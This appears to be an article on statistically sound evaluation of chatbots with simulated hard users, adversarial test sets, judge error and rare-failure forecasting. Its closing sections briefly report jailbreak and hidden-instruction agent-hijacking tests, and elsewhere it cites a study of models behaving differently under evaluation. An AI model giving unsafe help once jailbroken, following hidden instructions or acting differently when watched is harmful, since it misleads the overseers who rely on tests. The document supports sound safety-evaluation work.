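Evaluators avoid changing the task by writing paired versions of a scenario that have the same right answer and differ only in the feature under study. Xu and colleagues tried to do this with their damaged office tasks.

In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) tested models on 800 travel problems, presenting each problem once on its own and once as the last message in a conversation with a travel assistant. In one problem, the user wants the last train that arrives before sunset, which is at 19:57. When the problem appeared on its own, the model correctly chose a train leaving at 17:59. In the conversation, it wrongly gave sunset as 21:20 and recommended a train that arrives at 21:27, which is after even that time.

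Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. They did significantly worse in conversation, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Because the two versions were similar, Kartáč and colleagues could change one feature at a time to find the cause. Merging the user's messages into one raised the scores, and spreading an isolated problem over several turns lowered them. Removing the software tools often helped. Telling models to act as travel assistants hurt about half of them, even on an isolated problem. Spreading the problem over several turns therefore seems to be the main cause, but not the only one.

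The models also wrote much shorter replies in conversation and tended to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. Telling them to spend more time reasoning helped some of them, but a large gap remained. Kartáč and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, because they consider such models too slow and expensive for live service. The gap may be smaller for those models.

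The earlier messages in these conversations are fixed, so every model faces the same final question and the answers can be compared directly. But the test can't show whether a model would make a mistake in the second turn and build on it in the fifth.

Deng and colleagues ran live conversations in pairs, with each of 298 simulated users talking to five chatbots twice, once with only a profile and once with added instructions to escalate. An escalating user begins hesitantly, moves on to blame and frustration, then challenges the chatbot directly and ends in weary defiance. Escalation raised the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77%, and Llama 3 8B's from 79% to 91%. The other three chatbots had breakdowns in more than 90% of conversations without escalation, so their rates could not rise much.

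Most of these breakdowns are probably not sharp failures. The category includes formulaic sympathy and repeated refusals as well as agreeing with a user's excuses for causing harm, and GPT-4o averaged 7.8 out of 10 for quality in the same study. A language model assigned the labels. Three people reviewed 100 of them and accepted 92 by majority vote, but they agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance.

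### Difficult users, scripted and played

*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) automates the writing of difficult users. A language model generates profiles of possible users from a description of the chatbot, giving each a personality, a way of talking and a task. Ordinary users are designed around typical situations, while non-cooperative users are designed to push the chatbot to its limits and still behave like people. GPT-4o then plays these users, and a second program checks each of the chatbot's replies for breakdowns. In a test with a booking assistant, the non-cooperative users triggered breakdowns more effectively than the ordinary ones.

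This method needs no earlier conversations, so a developer can use it before launch. However, the invented users differ in many ways at once, so you can't tell from a failure which trait caused it. MedDialBench's fixed grid of patient behaviours makes the cause clearer, but it covers only the behaviours its designers thought of.

A scripted user can also be polite but hard to serve. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has 315 banking, airline and shopping tasks, and in most of them the user changes goals partway through. A bank customer might prove their identity, ask to see recent transactions and then dispute one of them as fraud. The simulated user has a list of goals that the agent never sees. It moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after the agent takes a useful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

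The table shows the results on the new airline tasks.

| Model | Goal changes that it recovered from | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% |

Rana and colleagues describe Gemini's recovery rate as a collapse. The rate is poor, but it counts as a sharp failure only if it is much worse than Gemini's other results. Gemini's task score is also low, and it recovered from only 53.5% of the changes in the shopping tasks.

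GPT-4o can score higher than Claude on recovery but lower on the tasks because of how recovery is defined. An agent counts as recovering if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. An agent that promptly hands a fraud case to a human specialist counts as failing to recover, although the customer may be better off.

Human experts can play difficult users themselves and react to a chatbot in ways that no script anticipated. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five experts do this with a companion chatbot for gamers, trained with the paper's new method. Some of the users they played contradicted themselves, for example by saying they loved dogs and later that they hated all furry animals. Others insulted the chatbot, tried to trick it into producing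 harmful content or said that they were going to end their lives. The experts then rated the chatbot and two earlier versions from 1 to 4.

All the averages were between 3.56 and 4.00. The self-contradicting users were the hardest for all three versions, and the newest version did best with them (3.76, compared with 3.56 for the weakest). Every version scored a perfect 4.00 with the users who tried to trick it, so that part of the test showed no difference between them.

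Peng and colleagues don't report the number of conversations or the spread of scores for this test. The omission matters most for the suicidal users, where the new chatbot averaged 3.95. If there were 60 conversations, three could have scored 3 and the rest 4, which a developer could ignore. But the average would be the same if 59 scored 4 and one scored 1, a failure the developer could not ignore.

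### Searching for failures and keeping them

A program can also search for failures by itself, and it can find weaknesses that nobody would have thought to test. Broadly, it tries many scenarios, scores the chatbot's responses, keeps the scenarios that went worst, and uses them to decide what to try next. TherapyProbe's search found scenarios in which users only hint at suicidal thoughts, and Murray and colleagues' search found simple requests that set off an unsuitable habit.

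A search for failures also turns up the judge's mistakes, because a good reply that the judge wrongly fails looks the same as a real failure. Mayr and colleagues tested their breakdown detector on older English and Japanese conversations that people had labelled. Of the English replies it flagged, 71.6% were real breakdowns, compared with about two thirds of all the English replies. The published figures imply that the detector flagged around 61% of the English replies that people considered fine, and around 15% of the Japanese ones.

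If only 5% of a modern chatbot's replies were breakdowns and the detector made errors at the Japanese rate, about four in five of its flags would be false alarms. At the English rate, more than nine in ten would be. The detector's error rates may be different for modern chatbots, but people still need to read the replies a search turns up before counting them as breakdowns.

Evaluators can filter existing scenarios by running one or more current models on them and keeping only the ones those models fail. OpenAI's tests for sensitive conversations are built in a similar way. In a related method, people write new items while a model responds. A writer might read a short passage and compose a statement that the model wrongly classifies as following from it. The item enters the set if other people agree that the model is wrong.

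Filtering is popular because it keeps a test hard. It also builds the weaknesses of particular models into the test, which can make later comparisons misleading.

### Is the simulated user realistic?

Most of these sets depend on a language model that plays the user. Evaluators often check whether the model follows its instructions, but it can do so without behaving like a person. Deng and colleagues, for instance, used an emotion classifier to confirm that anger and disgust peaked in the middle of the escalating conversations, as instructed. This doesn't show that angry people escalate in this way, and Deng and colleagues say that they did not set out to reproduce real users in full.

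Mayr and colleagues looked at the length and word variety of the simulated user's messages. Length is weak evidence of realism, because they had told the simulator how long its messages should typically be. The simulated messages used a wider variety of words than human users' messages, which is a small sign that the simulator was not quite realistic.

More direct evidence comes from *clem:todd* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025), in which language models of different sizes played customers trying to book restaurants, hotels and trains. Human raters then compared a simulated conversation with a human one about the same task. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would prefer the simulated conversation about 25 times out of 50. They preferred it 19 times when Qwen2.5-32B played the customer, which could be chance, but only 8 times when Llama 3.3 70B did, which is very unlikely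 to be chance.

GPT-4o also rated the simulated customers, but its scores barely reflected this difference. It gave Qwen 4.65 and Llama 4.42 for naturalness, and almost identical scores for coherence. An evaluator who relied on these ratings would have thought the two best simulators about equally realistic. GPT-4o also rated the smallest simulator, with one billion parameters, as more natural than three larger ones.

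The choice of simulator also affected how often the booking systems succeeded. Systems built on Qwen2.5-32B coped fairly well with incoherent customers by asking them to clarify, while those built on Llama 3.3 70B did worse when the customer was a small or inconsistent model. Chalamalasetti and colleagues measure this with

US-spread = highest success rate with any simulator − lowest success rate with any simulator

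where US stands for user simulator. A small US-spread is meant to show that a system is robust. Like other measures of spread, it is also small for a system that nearly always fails, and it can only grow as evaluators add simulators. It is most useful for comparing systems that have similar success rates and face the same simulators.

These customers were cooperative and wanted simple things. Whether language models can convincingly play distressed or hostile people is a harder question, and the best 2026 evidence comes from a different setting, an online game whose players chat with its characters. Peng and colleagues compared how long real players and a simulated user stayed in each conversation before leaving. An untrained model's conversation lengths had a correlation of −0.46 with those of the real players, so it tended to stay longer in the conversations that people left sooner. After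 training on a million examples from real conversations, the correlation was 0.74.

Most evaluators don't have a million conversations and instead tell a model whom to play. The negative correlation is a reason for them to be cautious, at least where a test depends on the user giving up. A distressed person may close the window after one cold reply, but a simulated one will usually keep talking for as long as the instructions say.

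Even the trained simulator ranked the chatbots differently from people. Its conversations with DeepSeek lasted slightly longer than those with one of the chatbots that Peng and colleagues trained by a standard method (4.26 exchanges compared with 4.11). When five experts talked to the same two chatbots, DeepSeek's conversations were clearly shorter (3.52 compared with 4.60). The newest chatbot had the longest conversations with both the simulator and the experts. Some disagreement was likely, because the simulator had learned from players of one game and the five experts were not a sample of ordinary players.

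One way to avoid the problem is to have people write the user's messages in advance, as clinicians and crisis counsellors did for DistressBench. The messages are then realistic, but they can't be adapted to what the chatbot has just said.

### What happens when evaluators keep the failures?

Suppose chatbot E fails about 100 of 400 scenarios by chance in one run, and evaluators make a hard set from those failures. When they run E on the set again, its score rises from 0% to about 75%, although E has not changed. Chatbot D fails the same scenarios every time, so it would still score 0% on a set made from its own failures.

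This is regression to the mean. Scenarios end up in the hard set partly because they are difficult for the chatbot and partly because it was unlucky, and the bad luck doesn't repeat. For a set that evaluators chose by its scores in one run, the expected score in the next run is roughly

expected score = overall mean + r × (score in the first run − overall mean)

where r is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. It is 1 for D and 0 for E. If a chatbot has a mean of 70 and an r of 0.6, and evaluators keep scenarios on which it averaged 30, they should expect about 46 next time. A developer who retrained the chatbot in the meantime might take credit for those 16 points.

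Correcting for this takes little extra work. After choosing the scenarios, evaluators run the old version on them again and compare the new version with that second result. They can also require repeated failures before they keep a scenario. If they keep only scenarios that produce a failure in all three of three runs, about six of E's 400 scenarios and all 100 of D's remain.

Repeating runs removes the luck but does not make the scenario set fair to different chatbots. Suppose chatbots G, H and K each pass 75% of 1,000 scenarios, with the same results on every run. G and H share half of their failures, while K's failures are independent of theirs.

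| Scenarios kept | Number | G | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Those that G fails | 250 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Those that H fails | 250 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Those that G or H fails | 375 | 33% | 33% | 75% |

The three chatbots are equally good, but G comes last on a set built from its own failures. Combining the failures of G and H makes the set fair between those two but leaves K with a large advantage. If K is newer than the set, its lead will look like progress. Real models share more of their failures than K does, so the effect is usually smaller.

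In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) filtered language test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models produced harder sets, but the ranking of the tested models could change considerably depending on which model did the filtering. In smaller experiments on sets that people had written to fool a particular model, that model scored disproportionately low.

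They also found that filtering favoured items on which human annotators disagreed. Something similar can easily happen with conversations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios have a faulty scoring guide that no reply can satisfy, and a good chatbot truly fails another 50. If the filter keeps only the scenarios scored as failures, half of them will be faulty. That share grows as chatbots improve, because real failures become rarer while the faulty scenarios remain.

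Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarially built tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities the tests should measure. They instead favor larger tests that have more reliable labels and cover those abilities properly.

Filtering scenarios by chatbots' results can help a developer who wants to repair known failures and does not need a fair ranking. A set of 1,000 ordinary conversations might contain three serious failures, while a filtered set lets the developer study a hundred. That makes a filtered set useful inside one company, but it does not justify using the set to rank competitors. For rankings, it is safer to choose scenarios for what happens in them, as SAGE and AgentChangeBench do, without using the results of any chatbot being ranked.

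### Does failure on a hard set predict failure in use?

There is little direct evidence on whether the chatbots that do worst with simulated users also fail their real users more often. SAGE, ChatChecker, AgentChangeBench and Deng and colleagues' escalating conversations test chatbots only with simulated users, and none compares the results with failures in real use.

Hard scenarios probably can't predict failures among real users with much precision, though the evidence is indirect. Xu and colleagues' robustness rankings barely carried over from one benchmark to the other, so they probably wouldn't carry over well to real use either. Peng and colleagues' experts and simulated users also disagreed about DeepSeek, although both were having fairly ordinary conversations.

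The paired studies give stronger reasons to worry about real use. People do ask for train times in the middle of a conversation, and in Kartáč and colleagues' tests that alone caused errors. Deng and colleagues found breakdowns in an average of 93% of escalating conversations about harmless subjects across the five chatbots, a rate no lower than for conversations about serious crimes. So even if a company's users rarely bring up anything shocking, it can't assume its chatbot is safe from these failures.

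To turn results on a hard set into a forecast, evaluators need to know how common each kind of user is:

expected failure rate in use = sum over kinds of user of (share of users × failure rate with that kind)

A chatbot that fails 40% of angry users and 5% of calm ones will fail 5.7% of users overall if 2% are angry, and 22.5% on a complaints line where half are angry. Rana and colleagues roughly accounted for the mix of users by giving more tasks to an impatient, businesslike customer, whom they consider the most common type. A company with records of its own conversations could count how often each type appears instead of guessing. Its forecast would still depend on simulated angry users causing the same failures as real ones, which it could check by having people score a sample of real conversations with angry users.

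## How many scenarios and runs are needed?

To forecast how often a chatbot will fail in real use, we need its failure rate with each kind of user, but a set of 30 scenarios might include only five with angry users. If the chatbot fails in one of those five, the 95% interval for its failure rate with angry users runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Standard deviations and worst scores from small sets are also imprecise, and the judge's mistakes add more error.

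### The precision of a mean and an SD

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the evaluators could have used. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's mean and the mean of the whole pool:

standard error = SD ÷ √n

With 30 scenarios and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average score extends 5.4 points (1.96 standard errors) either way. The average of the worst fifth uses only six of those scores. If scores follow a bell curve, its standard error is about 1.5 times as large, so its interval extends about 8 points either way.

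The SD has an error of its own. For scores that roughly follow a bell curve,

relative error of the SD ≈ 1 ÷ √(2(n − 1))

This gives 13% for 30 scenarios and 7% for 100. An SD of 15 from 30 scenarios has a 95% interval of about 12 to 20.

Suppose one chatbot has an SD of 15 and another has an SD of 22.5, each from 30 scenarios. The second SD is 50% larger, so the variance ratio is 2.25. That is just above the ratio of about 2.10 needed for significance at the 5% level in the standard two-sided test. If the true SDs differed by 50%, a test with 30 scenarios per chatbot would miss the difference more than 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50 scenarios per chatbot.

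Rare failures make the SD even less reliable. If a chatbot scores 0 on a random 5% of scenarios and 80 on the rest, its true SD is 17.4. But 21% of tests with 30 scenarios would contain no failure and give an SD of 0, while 19% would contain three or more and give an SD above 24.

For skewed scores, evaluators can use the Brown-Forsythe test, which replaces each score with its distance from that chatbot's median and compares the average distances. They can also use a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing scores and recalculates the SD each time. Neither method can account for failures that don't appear in the original sample.

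### Failure rates and lowest scores

For pass/fail results, Miller's standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed rate. With one failure in five, the 95% interval runs from −15% to 55%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which would mean the evaluator could be certain that the chatbot never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this formula for small tests. They simulated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap also did badly. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For one failure in five, the Wilson interval is about 4% to 62%. The wider range of 0.5% to 72% comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which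 guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually gives wider intervals than necessary.

With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for the failure rate after a perfect result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

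The table shows how precision improves with the number of scenarios. The last column assumes bell-curve scores with a mean of 70 and an SD of 10.

| Scenarios | Relative error of the SD | Upper limit on the failure rate after no failures | Typical lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 26% | 55 |
| 30 | 13% | 9.5% | 50 |
| 100 | 7% | 3% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.3% | 38 |

The lowest score falls from 55 to 38 even though the chatbot is the same in every row. To compare the lowest scores from sets of 100 and 30 similar scenarios, an evaluator can calculate the expected lowest of 30 scores drawn from the 100, using the worst-at-k formula with scenarios in place of runs.

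Evaluators can also mislead themselves by picking out the worst of many results. Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of failing in any run, and evaluators run each of 100 scenarios five times. The chatbot will fail at least twice on about two scenarios by chance, and a report could present them as scenarios on which it fails 40% of the time.

For a scenario chosen in advance, two or more failures in five runs would have a probability of only 2.3%. For the worst of 100 scenarios, a simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 100, to 0.05%. Even three failures in five, with a probability of 0.12%, would not meet that threshold, so the evaluators would need to rerun the suspicious scenarios.

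### What counts as an independent case?

All these formulas assume independent cases. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because they share whatever makes the scenario easy or hard. The turns of one conversation are also related, since an early misunderstanding can spoil everything after it. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

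where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios. With 30 scenarios, ten runs of each and an r of 0.6, the design effect is 6.4. The 300 runs are worth about 47 independent ones, and an interval that treats all 300 as independent is 2.5 times too narrow. Miller found a similar gap on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

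Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small language model and school maths problems. Some problems were variants of the same template, with different names or numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, the average score had an SD of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the SD was 9.2 points. In that case, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

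The same question arises for *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that audit patient records. Its 750 patient cases come from only 25 scenarios. If r were even 0.1, they would give as much information as about 190 independent cases.

A bootstrap can allow for this if the evaluator resamples whole scenarios. With a set of 30 scenarios, the evaluator draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs and turns of each scenario together. The evaluator then recalculates the measure, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of results. If scenarios come in families of close variants, the evaluator has to resample whole families.

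*Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of how language models handle social-engineering attempts in live dialogue, does this with 20 families and 10,000 repetitions. It uses the same draws for every model, so models are compared on the same scenarios. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between models, resampling whole pairings of models made the intervals for one comparison about 1.5 times as wide as treating each conversation as independent.

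Resampling whole groups works badly when there are very few groups. With 10 templates, Qiu's bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, this coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two software projects. It was 0% with 40 tasks from one project, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates r from earlier results on other scenarios or other models and widens the interval accordingly. On both benchmarks, this restored coverage for single-attempt scores to 93–98% when the problems came from few sources.

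When a test has few scenarios and failures are rare, the conclusion can depend on the statistical method. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 test items and found a difference in harmful replies with a p-value of 0.025 under the standard method, but 0.18 when the researchers resampled items. The difference was in the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples, but harmful replies were so rare in some of them that the estimated error became unstable. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main result, though a more cautious reader would want more items.

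### New scenarios or more runs?

With n scenarios and K runs of each,

variance of the mean = (between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs per scenario reduce only the within-scenario part of the variance of the mean. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the within-scenario variance is twice the between-scenario variance. Compared with one run per scenario, two runs reduce the variance of the mean by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

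Chatbot D always passes or always fails a given scenario, so repeating scenarios doesn't make its mean score more precise. If a chatbot has the same chance of success on every scenario, as chatbot E does, ten runs of one scenario are as informative about the mean as one run of each of ten scenarios. An evaluator who can do 300 runs and has 300 suitable scenarios gets the most precise mean by running each once. Repeats make more sense when clinicians have to write every scenario and a run costs little.

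Repeated runs are still needed to measure how much a chatbot's results vary on one scenario. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The overall score hardly changed, with an SD of 0.94 points around a mean of 67.3. But the agent passed only 15 of the 32 combinations every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Five runs are also too few to call those 15 safe, since a combination with a 45% failure rate would pass all five about 5% of the time.

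A paired comparison uses the difference between two chatbots' scores on each scenario. This improves precision without extra runs because the scenario's difficulty, which affects both chatbots, cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 if scores are also averaged over repeated answers.

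Pairing cannot remove differences in which scenarios are hard for each chatbot. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, these differences accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance in scores. Repeating the existing scenarios measures the differences there more precisely, but new scenarios are needed to see whether they balance out across other scenarios.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. To detect a true difference δ between two means 80% of the time, at the 5% level, the evaluator needs roughly

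n = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences ÷ δ²

Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions, assuming scores from 0 to 1 and a variance of 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable. With the same variance, an evaluation with 30 scenarios could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

To compare SDs or worst-fifth averages, the evaluator can resample scenarios, keeping both chatbots' scores for each scenario together, and calculate the difference between the chatbots each time. Pairing the scores this way probably helps less than it does for means, because the two chatbots may do worst on different scenarios.

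### How much of the spread comes from the judge?

If a judge's errors are unrelated to the true quality of the runs, their variances add:

observed variance = true variance + judge-error variance

A true SD of 8 and a judge-error SD of 6 give an observed SD of 10.

Data in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this effect can be large in therapy-style conversations. Five models each held ten-turn sessions with simulated patients in 50 scenarios, five times per scenario, and the same five models scored every session from 1 to 5. For GPT-5.2's sessions, real differences between scenarios and runs had a combined variance of 0.068, an SD of about 0.26. Judge noise and judges' reactions to particular sessions together added a variance of 0.207. An evaluator who scored each session once with a single judge would therefore expect the scores to have an SD of about 0.52,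 twice the SD from real differences alone.

Judges also differed in strictness. Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT-5.2's sessions an average of 4.51, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 3.39. When one judge scores everything, its strictness shifts the mean but not the SD. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges across scenarios so that strict and lenient ones cancel out in the mean. That works well for rankings, but it adds the differences between judges to the spread. In this example, the SD would rise to about 0.64. The lowest score might also come from the strictest judge rather than the worst run. An evaluator who rotates judges should correct for each judge's average strictness before calculating an SD or looking for the worst run.

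Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 judgements, with nine judges using a general scale from 0 to 5. On two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between the tested systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores. Judge error did not cause all the rest, which includes differences between questions that average out over a long test. But part of it came from judges favouring particular systems, and more questions don't reduce that part. With a single judge, reliability cannot exceed

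between-system variance ÷ (between-system variance + variance from judges favouring particular systems)

For MT-Bench, this limit was 0.60 with all nine judges, one of which was deliberately weak and another outdated. With only the six current judges, it rose to 0.80.

The scoring instructions also made a large difference. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers on matched data, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3.

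Asking judges which of two replies was better raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986, although that test included only 11 systems. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its reply first, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders. Such comparisons suit rankings better than safety tests, because the better of two replies can still be dangerous.

### Re-scoring the lowest results

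Judge error causes regression to the mean too. If true quality has an SD of 8 and judge error has an SD of 6, real differences make up 64% of the observed variance. If both follow bell curves, the true quality of a run that scored 25 points below the mean is on average only about 16 points below it. An independent second score of the same transcript would be about 9 points higher on average.

Evaluators should therefore have the lowest-scoring transcripts judged again, preferably by people or by different models that haven't seen the first scores, and count only the new scores for those transcripts. They should also include a random sample of other transcripts, because re-scoring only the low results would correct verdicts that were too harsh but not those that were too generous.

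The random sample also provides an estimate of the judge's error. If two scores of a transcript have independent errors of the same size,

judge-error variance = average of (first score − second score)² ÷ 2

Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of the true variance. The subtraction doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, which is a reason to include human reviewers. A technical problem can also make a judge look perfectly consistent. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were at first exact copies because the software had stored the earlier answers and returned them.

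Agreement with human ratings does not guarantee that a judge will recognise a bad reply. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, checked whether automatic evaluators scored a normal reply higher than one spoiled by adding a speaker label such as "teacher:", substituting a stock phrase, scrambling the grammar or repeating earlier parts of the conversation. Evaluators that agreed with human ratings about equally well could still score the spoiled replies differently. The evaluators are now dated, but anyone can repeat the check by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the judge catches.

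### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are too rare to show up in any test of practical size. If each conversation has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly include none, and even a test of a million has only a 63% chance of including at least one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures by estimating how likely each test query is to produce one. Two queries that each get a safe reply in a single run may have failure probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. Running each query many times can reveal the difference, and for some outputs evaluators can calculate the probability directly from the model.

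The method converts each query's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many kinds of distribution, the highest such scores follow a simple pattern as the number of queries n grows:

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). When the number of queries rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, or to three quarters of its size. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase. The forecast failure probability is then 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

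Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

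Those tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test with repeated full replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would fail in more than half of its runs.

The method assumes the test queries are a random sample of those the model will face in use. A stress-test set violates this assumption because evaluators chose it for difficulty, and attackers violate it when they adapt to the model's replies. The line also depends on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can change the forecast considerably, and the test may be too small to show how the most extreme queries behave. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of real requests.

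For long conversations, the method would be expensive and hard to trust. Evaluators would have to run each scenario hundreds of times with a simulated user, and a judge would have to score every run. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe run in 200, a scenario that truly fails once in a million runs would appear to fail 0.5% of the time. The highest scores could then be mostly judge errors, and extending the line to a million users would project those errors rather than real failures.

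## How should spread and sharp failures affect training and release?

Choosing which of two chatbot versions to release is easy if one has both the better mean and the better worst results. Otherwise, the choice depends on facts about real use that the test doesn't provide.

### When the mean and the worst results disagree

Suppose a developer tests chatbots V and W on 80 ordinary scenarios and 20 hard ones. A severe failure, such as overlooking a suicide plan, scores 0.

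| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each ordinary scenario | 90 | 80 |
| Score on each hard scenario without a severe failure | 60 | 60 |
| Severe failures in the 20 hard scenarios | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | 81.6 | 75.4 |
| Worst-fifth average | 48 | 57 |

V leads by 6.2 points on the mean, and W leads by 9 points on the worst-fifth average. To choose between them, the developer needs to know h, the share of real conversations that are hard, and C, how many points below zero a severe failure should score.

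V is 10 points better in every ordinary conversation. In hard conversations it fails severely 15 percentage points more often, which costs it 9 points on average (15% of 60) plus 0.15 × C. W is therefore the better choice when

h × (9 + 0.15 × C) > (1 − h) × 10

| Share of real conversations that are hard | W is better if C is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 207 |
| 5% | 1,207 |
| 1% | 6,540 |
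| 0.1% | 66,540 |

If more than about 53% of conversations are hard, W is better even when C is zero. If only 1% are hard, choosing V means accepting that one overlooked suicide plan is no worse than 660 ordinary conversations each scoring 10 points lower. A crisis service and a homework helper could therefore reasonably choose different chatbots from the same test results.

V may be the better choice because ordinary users count too, and there are many of them. A single judging error also distorts the mean less than the worst-fifth average. If the judge wrongly gave one of V's hard conversations a 0 instead of a 60, correcting the mistake would raise V's mean by 0.6 points and its worst-fifth average by 3. W's advantage may also be luck. When two equally good chatbots have five severe failures between them in 20 hard scenarios each, the failures split four to one or more unevenly about 34%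 of the time. By contrast, V's advantage appears in all 80 ordinary scenarios.

The case for W is that some harm can't be undone. Someone who gets a mediocre answer about a cover letter can ask again or look elsewhere, but if someone dies after a bad conversation, V's higher scores in other people's conversations don't make up for it.

Developers who don't want to put a number on C can instead set a limit on severe failures and choose the version with the highest mean among those that meet it. They can then reject both versions if neither meets the limit, but this approach takes a lot of testing. W's one failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take around 300 independent hard runs without a failure.

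### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Large developers release a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include long conversations with an adversarial simulated user about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI reports that in all three areas, a larger share of Astra's messages complied with the company's safety policies than did those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

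That share is an average over messages, so it doesn't show how many conversations went wrong. Suppose 100 conversations have 20 chatbot messages each, and 99% of the 2,000 messages comply. The 20 violations could all be in one conversation, or one in each of 20 conversations.

OpenAI uses a much stricter measure for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. An automated attacker makes n attempts over several turns, adapting to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, similarly estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions would succeed, and got 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The same rule would work for mental health if evaluators repeated each scenario and counted those in which every run was safe throughout.

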